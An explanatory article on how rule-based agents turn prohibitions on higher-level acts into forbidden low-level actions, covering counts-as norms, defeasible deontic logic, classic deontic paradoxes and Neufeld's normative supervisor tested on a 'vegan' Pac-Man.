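# How rule-based agents derive forbidden actions from forbidden higher-level acts

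## Low-level actions, higher-level acts and the norms that connect them

A rule-based agent is a program or robot that works out what it may do by reasoning from explicit rules. Most of the rules one would want it to follow come from law, professional codes or ordinary morality, and they forbid higher-level acts such as stealing, speeding or violating someone's privacy. An agent does a higher-level act by doing something else, as when a pedestrian jaywalks by stepping off the kerb in the wrong place. The agent can directly choose only low-level actions, such as opening a file, moving north or stepping off the kerb. To follow a rule against a higher-level act, it must therefore work out which of its available actions would amount to that act. Many of the methods for doing this come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission.

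Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a dissertation on agents that learn by reward and punishment, gives an example with only two norms:

- Violating patient privacy is prohibited.
- Accessing file X counts as violating patient privacy.

Suppose a hospital's software agent is about to open file X. The prohibition has nothing in it about files. The counts-as norm connects the file with privacy but forbids nothing, and a hospital could adopt it without having any rule against violating privacy. Neufeld makes the same point about an action already done: take the prohibition alone, add the fact that someone has accessed file X, and strictly speaking there is no violation yet, because the fact concerns a file and the prohibition concerns privacy. To get anywhere the agent has to put the pieces together:

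1. Opening the file makes it true that the agent accesses file X.
2. By the counts-as norm, it is then also true that the agent violates patient privacy.
3. The prohibition makes it obligatory that this not be true.
4. So opening the file would break the prohibition, and the agent should leave it closed.

People follow this reasoning without noticing the steps, but a program needs a rule for each one. The two norms alone are not enough to justify the "so" in the last line.

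### Two kinds of norm

"Violating patient privacy is prohibited" is a regulative norm, which makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted. "Accessing file X counts as violating patient privacy" is a constitutive norm, or counts-as norm, which classifies something for the purposes of the rules without determining whether anyone may do it.

The distinction between regulative and constitutive rules is best known from the philosopher John Searle. In *Constitutive Rules*, he explains that regulative rules govern behaviour that already exists, while constitutive rules make new forms of behaviour possible. Boella and van der Torre quote his examples of table manners and chess in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*. People would still eat without etiquette, but without the rules of chess, players would only be moving pieces of wood. Searle's formula for a constitutive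 rule is "X counts as Y in context C".

The formula typically leads from a brute fact, which holds whether or not any human institution exists, to an institutional fact, which requires one. For example, it is a brute fact that a field has a fence round it, and an institutional fact that the field is somebody's property. The steps can also be chained, since what counts as property may in turn count as taxable wealth.

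An agent needs only a practical version of Searle's distinction, in which brute facts are those it reads directly off its environment and institutional facts are those it has to derive. File X is hardly a brute fact in Searle's sense, since there would be no patient files without hospitals. Some of Neufeld's other constitutive norms, such as the one by which driving at 65 km/h counts as speeding, don't create a new activity as the rules of chess do. Philosophers dispute whether every institutional fact rests on a brute one. In the exchange *The Construction of Social Reality*, a critic objects that a blip on a computer disk represents money and does not itself count as money. An agent, however, can use a chain of counts-as norms only if the chain reaches something it can observe or do.

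The context in the formula is the set of facts under which the constitutive norm applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) illustrates this with shoplifting. Taking an item from a store and leaving without paying counts as stealing, provided the person is not the store's manager. The manager could make the same movements without stealing.

### Why not forbid the low-level action directly?

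A rule-maker could omit the intermediate category. Boella and van der Torre compare two small legal systems, one that forbids entering a fenced field and another that forbids trespassing on property and counts a fenced field as property. In their example, both systems produce the same violations in the same situations, so the category of property does not change what anyone may do.

Putting a category such as property between the physical facts and the rules can make a legal system easier to maintain. Suppose a system has ten rules about property and twenty ways in which a field can become property. Writing every rule directly in terms of the physical facts takes two hundred rules, while using the category takes thirty. New ways of becoming property are also easier to add. Boella and van der Torre give the example of inheritance, where one new constitutive norm brings inherited fields under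 all the existing property rules without any rewriting. They compare this with data abstraction in programming, where a programmer can change how a data type works internally without changing the programs that use it. Because constitutive norms are themselves extra rules, they are worth adding where many regulative norms share the same conditions or where the system changes often. With only one file and one prohibition, they would make the system longer, so brevity alone would not justify them.

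But the longer version also shows the reason for the prohibition, which, as Neufeld points out, a reader of "Accessing file X is prohibited" would have to guess. In an example from the dissertation, Neufeld took norms for a computer game in which a merchant gathers resources and compiled them into direct constraints on the merchant's behaviour. The resulting constraints did not mention the higher-level reasons for them, deforestation and the obligation to be environmentally friendly, so anyone inspecting the agent could see what it must not do but could not tell why.

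Higher-level prohibitions can also cover new cases without being amended, but somebody has to give a rule-based agent the norms that classify those cases as violations. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, remarks that it may be impossible to describe exhaustively everything that breaks a norm, and offers "moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe" as one condition of safety among possibly many. A human driver told to "drive safely" will infer many of the others, but an agent with only the one-metre norm will not treat other hazards as unsafe until somebody adds norms that cover them.

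### Obligation, prohibition and two sorts of permission

Logicians write O(p) for "p is obligatory" and F(p) for "p is forbidden". They define F(p) as O(¬p), where ¬ means "not", so forbidding someone to violate privacy means obliging them not to violate it. Most norms in practice are conditional and are written O(p | q), meaning "when q holds, p is obligatory". Neufeld's example is an obligation to lock the door when it is night. Once it is night, the reasoner can sometimes infer the unconditional obligation O(lock), a step called factual detachment.

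*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes weak from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if one cannot prove from the rules that it is forbidden. Strong permission requires a rule that explicitly grants it, typically as an exception to a prohibition. The paper's example is a building site sign that reads "No admittance. Authorised personnel only", which forbids entry in general but permits it for authorised personnel.

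If an agent has the prohibition on violating privacy but not the norm about file X, it cannot prove that opening the file breaks a rule, so opening the file is weakly permitted. The agent therefore cannot tell an innocent action from one that its designers forgot to classify.

Neufeld defines a normative system as a set of constitutive norms, a set of regulative norms and a way of settling conflicts between norms, such as numerical weights or a priority ordering. For example, speeding is forbidden, but a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed, and a priority ordering can put that obligation above the prohibition. An action violates the system if the norms, together with the facts about the situation and the action, yield both O(p) and ¬p for some p, meaning that something obligatory is not the case. The definition takes all the norms together because opening file X violates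 the whole system but not the privacy prohibition alone.

### Defeasible deontic logic, with one derivation

To draw these conclusions mechanically, the agent needs a logic that can handle exceptions. Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, has an axiom by which O(p) rules out O(¬p), so conflicting obligations produce a contradiction. It also cannot handle strong permissions. Neufeld instead uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a new fact or a stronger rule can overturn an earlier conclusion. Computing all the conclusions takes time that grows only linearly with the size of the theory.

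A theory in this logic begins with facts, which are beyond dispute. Its rules come in three sorts:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. *Representation results for defeasible logic* gives "Emus are birds".
- A defeasible rule (⇒) normally delivers its conclusion but gives way to contrary evidence, as "birds fly" does when the bird is an emu.
- A defeater (⇝) never proves anything. All it can do is block the conclusion of a rule on the other side.

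A superiority relation specifies which rule takes precedence when two rules have contradictory conclusions, and has no effect otherwise. Each rule also has a subscript, which is C if the rule is constitutive and its conclusion is a fact, or O if the rule is regulative and its conclusion is an obligation.

Defeaters are a good way to write strong permissions. Governatori and colleagues consider a norm that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. A defeater for the exception lifts the prohibition when the sign is present, without obliging anyone to make a U-turn. If the exception were instead written as an obligation rule stronger than the prohibition, every driver who reached the sign would be obliged to make one.

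Here is the patient-file example as a theory, with an exception for emergencies that is not in the original:

```
fact:  access_X
r1:    access_X →C violate_privacy
r2:    ⇒O ¬violate_privacy
r3:    emergency ⇝O violate_privacy
```

Nothing stands before the arrow in r2, so the rule applies unconditionally. The superiority relation is empty.

To determine whether violating privacy is forbidden in this theory, the reasoner checks whether O(¬violate_privacy) is defeasibly provable. The proof has three phases. First, the reasoner needs an argument for the conclusion, which means a strict or defeasible rule for it whose conditions all hold. Rule r2 qualifies because it has no conditions. Second, the reasoner looks for counter-arguments, and r3 is the only candidate. Rule r1 also ends in violate_privacy, but it is a constitutive rule, and the fact that someone is doing something is not an argument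 against its being forbidden. Third, the reasoner must rebut the counter-argument, either by showing that one of its conditions is not provable or by finding a stronger applicable rule for the prohibition. No fact or rule in the theory yields "emergency", so r3 does not apply and O(¬violate_privacy) is defeasibly provable.

violate_privacy follows strictly from the fact and r1. It is therefore provable both that the agent is obliged not to violate privacy and that it does violate privacy, which is a violation of the normative system by Neufeld's definition. If "emergency" is added to the facts, r3 applies and no rule outranks it. The prohibition is then no longer provable, so there is no violation, though the agent is not obliged to open anything.

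In this theory, though, access_X is one of the facts, which means the agent has already opened the file. An agent that is still deciding whether to open it has no such fact. Without this fact, r2 still forbids violating privacy, but O(¬access_X), the prohibition on opening the file, does not follow, because the logic can prove only the given facts and conclusions that appear at the head of a rule, and no rule here has ¬access_X at its head.

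## Why a prohibition passes down to an action, and where the inference fails

The norms about the patient file did not yield a prohibition on opening file X, although most people would immediately infer one from them. That inference needs a justification, which depends partly on what one takes an action to be.

### One event or two acts

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who moves his arm up and down. By doing so he works a pump, by working the pump he fills a house's water tank, and because the water contains poison he poisons the people who live there. Anscombe argues that this is one action with four descriptions. Donald Davidson takes the same view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) about someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler.

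On this view, a clerk who violates a patient's privacy by opening file X at noon has performed only one act, so the prohibition does not have to pass from one act to another. If that act is forbidden, it is forbidden under any description, just as an illegally parked car is illegally parked whether one calls it "the blue car" or "the doctor's car". The clerk has violated the patient's privacy even without knowing what was in the file, though blame may depend on that knowledge.

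In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman counts opening the file and violating privacy as two acts. He defines an act as an agent's having a certain property at a certain time, and these are different properties. Part of his evidence is the word "by". The clerk violates privacy by opening the file but does not open the file by violating privacy, and nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself. Goldman says that opening the file generates the violation of privacy. One act can generate another through a cause, as when flipping a switch turns on a light, or through a convention, as when a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out the window. If he is right, even the particular case needs a principle that carries the prohibition from the generated act back to the act that generates it.

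An agent that is still choosing has a problem on either view, because no event has happened yet for anyone to redescribe. It has only types of action to consider, and one type can have innocent and guilty instances. A doctor treating the patient may open file X quite properly. So the agent needs a statement that connects the two types, and a way of reasoning from it. On Davidson's picture the reasoning could be an ordinary syllogism about events:

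- Every event that is a violation of privacy is forbidden.
- In this context, every opening of file X would be a violation of privacy.
- So, in this context, every opening of file X is forbidden.

This inference needs no special logic of obligation, since "forbidden" works like any other adjective. Standard deontic logic instead attaches the obligation operator O to whole propositions, such as "the agent violates privacy", and cannot express that two propositions describe the same event. It therefore needs a more general principle to reach the conclusion, and that principle also has unwanted consequences.

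### The principle of inheritance

Inheritance is the principle that if A implies B and B is forbidden, then A is forbidden. Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, in *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), state it for obligation, saying that if p implies q is a theorem, then so is O(p) implies O(q). In standard deontic logic, a short proof derives the version for prohibitions from two of the logic's assumptions, that every theorem is obligatory and that O(p → q) and O(p) together yield O(q).

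1. A → B is a theorem, by assumption.
2. So ¬B → ¬A is a theorem, since an implication can always be turned round in this way.
3. So O(¬B → ¬A) is a theorem, because every theorem is obligatory.
4. So O(¬B) → O(¬A), by the second assumption.
5. So F(B) → F(A), because F(p) means O(¬p).

The usual semantics divides possible worlds into those that are acceptable under the rules and those that are not. O(p) is true when p holds in every acceptable world. If B is forbidden, O(not B) is true, so no acceptable world contains B. If every world that contains A also contains B, then no acceptable world contains A either, so A is also forbidden.

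Line 1 requires the implication to be a theorem, which means it must be true by logic alone, like "whoever commits burglary at night commits burglary." "Whoever opens file X violates privacy" isn't a theorem, because it depends on what the hospital has decided. Requiring only that the implication happen to be true would forbid too much. In classical logic, an implication with a false first half is true. So if the agent in fact opens no files, "if the agent opens file Y, it violates privacy" is true for every file Y in the building, and the agent would be forbidden to open any of them.

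The proof relies on line 3, which amounts to O(A → B), meaning that in every acceptable world, if the agent opens the file, it violates privacy. Simply assuming this would be circular. Since B is forbidden, no acceptable world contains B, so A → B holds in all of them only if none contains A, which is the prohibition the proof is supposed to establish. The premise therefore needs independent support, and a counts-as norm is the natural place to look for it.

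#### Prohibitions and obligations behave differently

A prohibition on B rules out every way of doing B, whereas an obligation to do B leaves open how to do it. Suppose a hospital obliges its software agent to inform a patient's family, which the agent can do by phone or letter. In some acceptable worlds it phones, and in others it writes. Informing the family is obligatory because the agent does it in all of these worlds, but neither phoning nor writing is obligatory. One way becomes obligatory only if all the others are ruled out.

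An agent can therefore test a prohibition one action at a time. A single file that counts as confidential is enough to break the privacy rule, whatever else the agent does that day. But failing to phone doesn't break an obligation by itself, so the agent has to consider what else it will do before it can tell whether it will fail the family.

In standard deontic logic, a prohibition on "p or q" can safely be passed down to p and to q, but a permission cannot. Whoever may not have "cake or ice cream" may not have cake and may not have ice cream. People also take "you may have cake or ice cream" to allow either, but Gabbay and colleagues show the problem with adding a rule that permission for "p or q" permits p and permits q. The logic already holds that if p is permitted, so is "p or q", for any q. The new rule would then permit q, so if anything were permitted, everything would be.

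### Helping the victim, posting the letter and killing gently

Doubts about inheritance are much older than modern deontic logic. Hilpinen and McNamara discuss two twelfth-century examples in their historical chapter for Gabbay and colleagues. Peter of Poitiers observed that a sinner who repents of a sin must be guilty of one, but someone who wills to repent doesn't will to be guilty. Stephen Langton's example was a man who visits his sick father. The visit implies that the father is sick, but if the man ought to make the visit, it doesn't follow that his father ought to be sick.

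Arthur Prior brought the problem into modern logic in 1958 as the Good Samaritan paradox. In its prohibition form, the argument starts from the premise that if Jones helps Smith, who has been robbed, then someone has robbed Smith. Robbing Smith is forbidden, so by inheritance it is forbidden for Jones to help Smith, who has been robbed.

The derivation is mathematically valid, because the acceptable worlds contain no robberies and therefore nobody who helps a robbery victim. But Jones is in a world where the robbery has already happened, and it is bad advice to tell him that a better world would not need his help. The same problem arises when only one person is involved. A robber can repent of a robbery only if it happened, so the same reasoning forbids repentance. In Lennart Åqvist's 1967 version, a bank guard can know that a robbery is happening only if it is happening, so if robberies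 are forbidden, the guard is forbidden to know about one. A program that monitors a network for break-ins and reasons this way would be forbidden to detect any.

In all these cases, the forbidden act is a precondition for the thing the prohibition passes to. Jones can help only if there has been a robbery, but helping the victim does not count as robbing him. The same goes for repenting and for the guard's knowledge. The paradox would therefore seem to disappear if prohibitions passed only from B to actions that count as B.

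#### Ross's letter

Alf Ross's 1941 paradox comes from applying the same principle to obligations. If you post the letter, then you post it or burn it. So if you ought to post the letter, you ought to post it or burn it. Someone who burned the letter could then claim to have met at least one obligation.

Some logicians think this is only an odd thing to say. Gabbay and colleagues report that Hector-Neri Castañeda considered the inference correct and attributed its oddness to how people use language. He has a point if the agent checks every norm, because burning the letter still breaks the obligation to post it, and meeting the weaker obligation to post or burn it doesn't excuse that. But the inference can mislead an agent that adds up its violations. Such an agent breaks both obligations if it neither posts nor burns the letter, but only the original one if it burns it, so burning looks like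 the better choice. To avoid this, the agent should count breaches only of norms that somebody actually laid down. An agent that derives prohibitions on low-level actions needs the same precaution, or it will count opening file X as two offences.

Limiting inheritance to counts-as relations would also block Ross's inference, on any ordinary understanding of "counts as". Posting a letter doesn't count as posting-or-burning it, because no post office or court has such a category and nobody has reason to create one.

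#### Gentle murder

James Forrester's paradox of 1984 is harder to remove. It starts from three statements that all seem capable of being true together:

- Smith ought not to kill Jones.
- If Smith is going to kill Jones, he ought to kill him gently.
- Smith is going to kill Jones.

The second and third statements seem to imply that Smith ought to kill Jones gently. Killing gently implies killing, so by inheritance Smith ought to kill Jones. This contradicts the first statement, since standard deontic logic does not allow an act to be both obligatory and forbidden. The prohibition form produces a contradiction more directly. Killing is forbidden, so killing gently is forbidden, yet Smith ought to kill gently.

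Requiring that A count as B does not solve the problem here, because killing someone gently clearly counts as killing him. A rule against killing that allowed gentle killing would be a very bad rule. An agent should therefore infer "killing gently is forbidden" from "killing is forbidden", and the problem must have another source.

The step most likely at fault is factual detachment, which turned "if Smith is going to kill Jones, he ought to do it gently" into a plain obligation to kill gently. One standard treatment ranks worlds with no killing best, those with a gentle killing next, and those with a brutal killing last. "Killing is forbidden" and "killing gently is forbidden" are both true because the best worlds contain no killing. "If Smith kills, he ought to kill gently" is also true, because it concerns only the best of the worlds in which he kills. The three statements are now consistent,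 so this treatment keeps inheritance and rejects factual detachment, at least in cases like this one. Rejecting it seems right while Smith can still put the weapon down, but less so if the killing were already under way and he could no longer stop it.

Others have kept the detachment and proposed different solutions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1985 that the obligation concerns only the manner of the killing: there will be a killing, and *it* ought to be gentle. Lou Goble rejected this solution in 1991 and argued for giving up inheritance instead.

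Goble and Frank Jackson had reasons beyond this one puzzle for giving up inheritance. They connect what someone ought to do with what would happen if she did it. Suppose a visitor who entered a hospital ward would in fact talk loudly and wake the patients. On this kind of view she ought not to enter, because things would go worse if she did. But if she entered in silence, she would wake nobody and cheer up her friend. Inheritance therefore fails, because entering is forbidden but entering in silence, which implies entering, is not.

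This is a sensible way to give advice about consequences but a poor way to read a "No entry" sign, which applies to quiet visitors as well as noisy ones. Prohibitions in laws and professional codes mostly work like the sign, covering every instance of the act unless someone has made an exception. The visitor's case therefore gives little reason to doubt that a rule against violating privacy covers each way of violating it.

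### Which kinds of counts-as carry a prohibition

Unlimited inheritance is a theorem of standard deontic logic, so adding a clause to the logic cannot limit inheritance to counts-as relations. One has to weaken O so that unlimited inheritance is no longer provable, and then add a narrower rule: if A counts as B in context C, and B is forbidden in C, then A is forbidden in C.

The narrower rule also helps avoid an unwanted obligation. If the agent ought to open file X in an emergency, ordinary inheritance and the premise O(A → B) together imply that it ought to violate privacy. The narrower rule implies this only if not violating privacy counts as not opening file X, and no hospital would adopt a norm like that.

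Everything now depends on which actions count as B, and logicians have not agreed on what kind of conditional "counts as" is.

#### Counts-as as classification

Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, treat counts-as statements as classifications and separate three readings. In simple classification, "A counts as B in C" means that B holds in every world of context C where A holds. Proper classification, a stronger reading, adds that A holds without B in at least one world outside the context. A constitutive rule also requires the implication from A to B to belong to a set of rules that defines the context, so that the context consists of exactly the worlds where those rules hold.

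On any of these readings, and with a standard O, F(A) follows from F(B) if all the acceptable worlds lie inside the context. This condition is reasonable when one institution issues both norms, but it can fail when two institutions are involved. Suppose a traffic code counts bicycles as vehicles and a park has its own ban on vehicles. Whether one may ride a bicycle in the park depends on whether the park uses the traffic code's categories.

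Using these readings to limit inheritance causes problems. "Jones helps Smith, whom someone has robbed" logically implies "someone has robbed Smith", so the implication holds in every world and therefore in every context. On the simplest reading, Jones's help then counts as the robbery of Smith, and the Good Samaritan paradox returns. Proper classification avoids the paradox by excluding implications that hold everywhere. But "Smith kills Jones gently" also logically implies "Smith kills Jones", so proper classification excludes that implication too, and a prohibition on killing no longer applies to gentle killing.

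A test that uses only possible worlds cannot separate the two cases, because both implications hold in every world. The cases differ because the gentle killing and the killing are one event, while the help and the robbery are two. When events are counted this way, as Davidson counts them, the syllogism about events gives the right answer in both cases. Without an account of events like this, a designer has to supply the difference by hand, for example with a norm that killing gently counts as killing.

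Classification may also be the wrong way to understand some counts-as norms. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* contrasts "bikes count as vehicles", which reads like a definition, with the norm that raising a hand at an auction counts as making a bid, where raising the hand seems to create the bid. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, distinguish counting as something from causing it. The distinction matters for prohibitions because people do many forbidden things by causing them. When someone pulls a trigger and the bullet kills a person, the act is a killing without any convention that makes it one. A principle limited to counts-as norms will miss such cases unless the agent also has rules about causes or "counts as" is defined to include them.

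#### Jones and Sergot's conditional

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, whose 1996 paper began the formal study of counts-as, set out the principles the relation should obey rather than defining it in simpler terms. Grossi and Jones summarise these principles for Gabbay and colleagues. If A counts as B and also as C, it counts as "B and C". If A and C each count as B, then "A or C" counts as B. Counts-as is also transitive, so if A counts as B and B counts as C, then A counts as C. For transitivity, Jones and Sergot relied on Goldman's work on acts that generate others by convention.

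The logic has no principle that A counts as A, and "A counts as B" does not imply that "A and C" counts as B. So helping a robbed man does not count as robbery merely because it implies that a robbery took place. Killing gently does not count as killing either, until someone adds a norm that it does.

Jones and Sergot also introduce an operator that can be written D(p), meaning "p holds as far as the institution is concerned". If an officer pronounces a couple married, and the pronouncement counts as their being married, then D(they are married) follows. Likewise, if the agent opens file X, then it has violated privacy as far as the hospital is concerned.

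Nothing in this connects D with O, so deriving F(A) from F(B) needs an extra premise. The narrow rule that if A counts as B and B is forbidden, then A is forbidden is enough. The more general premise "whatever holds for the institution ought to hold" is too strong. As soon as the agent opened the file, D(the agent violates privacy) would be true, and it would follow that the agent ought to violate privacy.

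Even the narrower rule can forbid too much. In a standard example that Boella and van der Torre repeat against treating counts-as as exceptionless, a bidder's raised hand counts as a bid unless he is scratching his head with it. Suppose that the auctioneer's staff may not bid. By the narrower rule, they may not raise a hand. If O still obeys ordinary inheritance, they also may not raise a hand to scratch their heads, although doing so is not a bid. The derived prohibition must therefore be limited to contexts in which raising a hand counts as a bid.

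#### Without "A counts as A"

Boella and van der Torre reject "A counts as A" because they regard a brute fact as a different kind of thing from a legal category. In their logic, applying the constitutive norms to the fact that a field has a fence gives only "property" as output, without the original fact. Because some regulative norms may still refer to brute facts, they combine those facts with the institutional ones before applying the regulative norms.

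Their logic also has no rule of contraposition, so it cannot derive "not A is obligatory" from "A counts as B" and "not B is obligatory". F(A) therefore does not follow from F(B). If A is already among the facts, however, the system can still detect the breach, as the defeasible theory of the patient file did.

The table shows the consequences of each reading of "A counts as B". The last two columns show what follows if a prohibition on B passes down to A only where A counts as B in the sense given on the left.

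| Relation between A and B | Does F(A) follow from F(B)? | Is helping a robbery victim forbidden? | Is killing gently forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implication | Yes | Yes, wrongly | Yes |
| Classification in a context | Yes, if all acceptable worlds lie in the context | Yes, wrongly | Yes |
| Proper classification | Yes, on the same condition | No | No, wrongly |
| Jones and Sergot's conditional | Only with an extra premise | No | Only if a norm classifies it as killing |
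| Boella and van der Torre's conditional | No, but a violation follows once A is a fact | No | No, but it is a violation if a norm classifies it as killing |

Boella and van der Torre's example of the fenced field does not need inheritance, because its constitutive norm classifies the circumstances and the formal model treats trespassing as an action the agent chooses directly. Once the field counts as property, the obligation not to trespass follows by forward reasoning from a rule whose condition holds. In the hospital example, the constitutive norm classifies the act itself, so forward reasoning comes too late to prohibit the act beforehand. The designer must therefore add an explicit transfer rule under which opening file X is forbidden whenever violating privacy is forbidden.

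## Two ways for an agent to compute which actions are forbidden

A designer can write the missing transfer rule by hand. The agent can also do without the rule by running a violation check, in which it supposes that it has opened file X, derives what this counts as, and tests whether it would have broken a prohibition. Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien built both procedures into the normative supervisor, a program that works out which of a learning agent's actions the norms forbid.

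The main test case is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character moves through a maze eating food pellets and loses if it collides with a ghost. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and it can eat them for 200 extra points each. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added the norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, and called the result "vegan" Pac-Man. Eating a ghost is a higher-level act because Pac-Man can directly choose only North, South, East, West or Stop, and it eats a ghost by ending up in the same cell as a scared one.

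### The transfer rule

Each of the five actions needs a counts-as norm that connects it with eating. Going north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and "in north range", which means at most one cell away from the cell Pac-Man would move into. (The extra cell is a cautious choice, because the ghost moves too.) As an ordinary constitutive rule, this is:

```
scared, north_range, North →C eat
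```

The rule is correct, but the agent cannot use it to derive "Pac-Man must not go north" from "Pac-Man must not eat". As with the patient file, the logic only allows inference from a rule's conditions to its conclusion.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore rewrite the norm as a transfer rule:

```
scared, north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North
```

If the ghost is scared and in north range, and eating is forbidden, then going north is forbidden. The rule forbids going north only when a scared ghost is in north range. Because it also requires that eating be forbidden, the prohibition on going north disappears if a designer later drops the vegan norm. A rule without that condition would stay in force until someone deleted it.

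Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,4), the cell directly to the north. Distances are in horizontal and vertical steps.

| Action | Pac-Man's cell afterwards | Steps from the ghost's present cell | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | (2,4) | 0 | Yes |
| Stop | (2,3) | 1 | Yes |
| South | (2,2) | 2 | No |
| East | (3,3) | 2 | No |
| West | (1,3) | 2 | No |

The theory behind the first two rows is:

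```
facts: pacman_2_3, ghost_2_4, scared
r1:    pacman_2_3, ghost_2_4 →C north_range
r2:    pacman_2_3, ghost_2_4 →C stop_range
r3:    ⇒O ¬eat
r4:    scared, north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North
r5:    scared, stop_range, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬Stop
```

Rule r1 derives north_range from the two positions. Rule r3 has no conditions and no other rule opposes it, so O(¬eat) is provable. These two results and the fact that the ghost is scared satisfy r4, so O(¬North) follows. The prohibition on stopping follows in the same way from r2 and r5, because the ghost might step onto Pac-Man's cell. The theory has similar transfer rules for the other three moves, but their range conditions are not provable, so no prohibition follows. The supervisor writes new versions of rules like r1 and r2 whenever the positions change, because this was faster than giving the theorem prover the rules for every pair of cells at once.

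Whether the verdicts are right depends on how range is defined. Neufeld's dissertation describes it as a distance of 1, while the earlier paper uses "one or fewer". Read literally, the dissertation's version would forbid Pac-Man from standing still next to the ghost but allow it to move onto the ghost's cell.

#### Why obligations cannot be rewritten in the same way

An obligation leaves open how to meet it, and an example from Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, shows what happens if a designer ignores this. In the merchant game, bandits attack the merchant, who is then obliged to negotiate. Unloading its goods counts as negotiating, and suppose that singing does too. Rewriting both norms in the style of the transfer rule gives:

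```
O(negotiate), attacked ⇒O unload
O(negotiate) ⇒O sing
```

The merchant can do only one thing at a time, so the theory needs rules by which doing one action counts as not doing any other. An obligation to unload then forbids singing, and vice versa. The designer wanted to allow either unloading or singing and to forbid fighting, but the two obligations now conflict, and nothing in the theory resolves the conflict. Deleting the one-action-at-a-time rules removes the conflict, but without them there is no way to derive that fighting is forbidden.

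Even for prohibitions, the dissertation generally uses more than one rule for each counts-as norm. Besides the transfer rule, a second rule works upwards, deriving "Pac-Man ought to eat" from "Pac-Man ought to go north", and a third derives "eat" as a fact from "Pac-Man ought to go north". As a general principle, the second rule would bring back the unwanted duty to violate privacy in an emergency, but it is included so that a later calculation gives the right result when every action is forbidden. Neufeld concedes that the choice of rules is "in part a pragmatic matter" and that a designer may need different ones for a different set of norms.

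### The violation check

The violation check leaves the counts-as norms as they are and changes the facts instead. For each available action, the supervisor does the following:

1. Add the action to the facts, as if the agent had done it.
2. Derive everything that follows from the facts and the norms.
3. Look for some p that is obligatory but that the theory does not prove to be the case.
4. If there is such a p, treat the action as a violation.

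On the Pac-Man grid, the theory for testing North keeps r1, r2 and r3 and replaces the transfer rules:

```
facts: pacman_2_3, ghost_2_4, scared, North
r6:    scared, north_range, North →C eat
r7:    scared, stop_range, Stop →C eat
r8:    ⇒C ¬eat
```

Rule r6 now applies and yields "eat". Rule r8 yields "Pac-Man does not eat" by default, but it is defeated here because "eat" follows strictly from the facts. Pac-Man is obliged not to eat, and the theory cannot prove that it doesn't eat, so going north is a violation. With Stop in place of North, r7 leads to the same result. With South, East or West, neither r6 nor r7 applies, so r8 yields "Pac-Man does not eat" and Pac-Man has met its obligation. These verdicts match those from the transfer rule.

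Without the default r8, every action would count as a violation. If Pac-Man goes east, the theory can't prove either that it eats a ghost or that it doesn't, and step 3 counts an action as a violation whenever the theory fails to prove the obligatory thing, which here is not eating a ghost. A designer could avoid the default by making step 3 stricter, so that an action is a violation only if the theory proves that the obligatory thing is false. But the stricter test would miss some breaches of positive obligations. When the merchant fights the bandits, the theory fails to prove that it negotiates, but no norm makes fighting count as not negotiating, so only the original test detects the breach. If the merchant unloads or sings, the theory does prove that it negotiates, so both actions pass and the conflict never arises.

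The default also means that a way of eating ghosts that the designers forgot to classify will pass the check.

The check adds only the action to the facts, not the state it leads to, so a prohibition on being somewhere needs extra norms. Neufeld wanted to forbid the merchant from being in dangerous areas, but adding "North" to the facts does not establish that the merchant is in danger, even if there is danger to the north. The norms therefore had to include a new act, entering danger, with one counts-as norm for each direction and a default like r8.

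#### Defining the forbidden act by its outcome

Jan Odelstad and Magnus Boman, in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (2004), define a prohibited act by the state it would bring about. An agent that can predict the results of its actions could therefore check the predicted state. If going north would lead to a state in which Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, the move is forbidden, even without a norm about going north.

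The weakness of such a definition is that different acts can lead to the same state. Neufeld ran into this problem in a separate attempt to express the merchant's norms purely in terms of states. The constraint was meant to forbid cutting wood, described as being at a tree now and at a cell with wood next. But if loose wood already lies in a cell beside a tree, a merchant who walks from the tree to the wood fits the description without cutting anything, so the constraint forbids the walk too. The difference between the two acts often matters in law and morality. The violation check can distinguish them because it specifies the action as well as the circumstances.

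### Cost, explanation and work for the designer

With the transfer rule, one run of the theorem prover per step covers all five actions, as long as at least one of them is allowed. The violation check needs a separate run for each action. In Neufeld's tests of vegan Pac-Man, which used the transfer rule, the theory rarely had more than 50 rules and a run took 1.1 milliseconds on average, so five runs per step would have been manageable. The extra runs matter more for an agent that must react very fast, or for training over millions of steps.

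In the 2024 paper, Neufeld proposes a way to avoid most of the repetition. Many game states differ only in facts that are irrelevant to the norms, so the prover can run once for each action under each combination of relevant facts. The number of violations is stored in a table called a normative filter, and the agent then looks it up instead of running the prover again. The number of combinations can double with each additional relevant fact, so the filter is practical only when few facts matter to the norms.

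The explanations also differ. With the transfer rule, the supervisor derives an explicit prohibition on going north from the prohibition on eating ghosts. With the violation check, it finds only that Pac-Man would eat a ghost if it went north, and that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. A person might well give the second explanation, which refers only to norms that somebody laid down. Because the check derives no separate prohibition on going north, it also avoids counting one offence twice, once as eating and once as going north.

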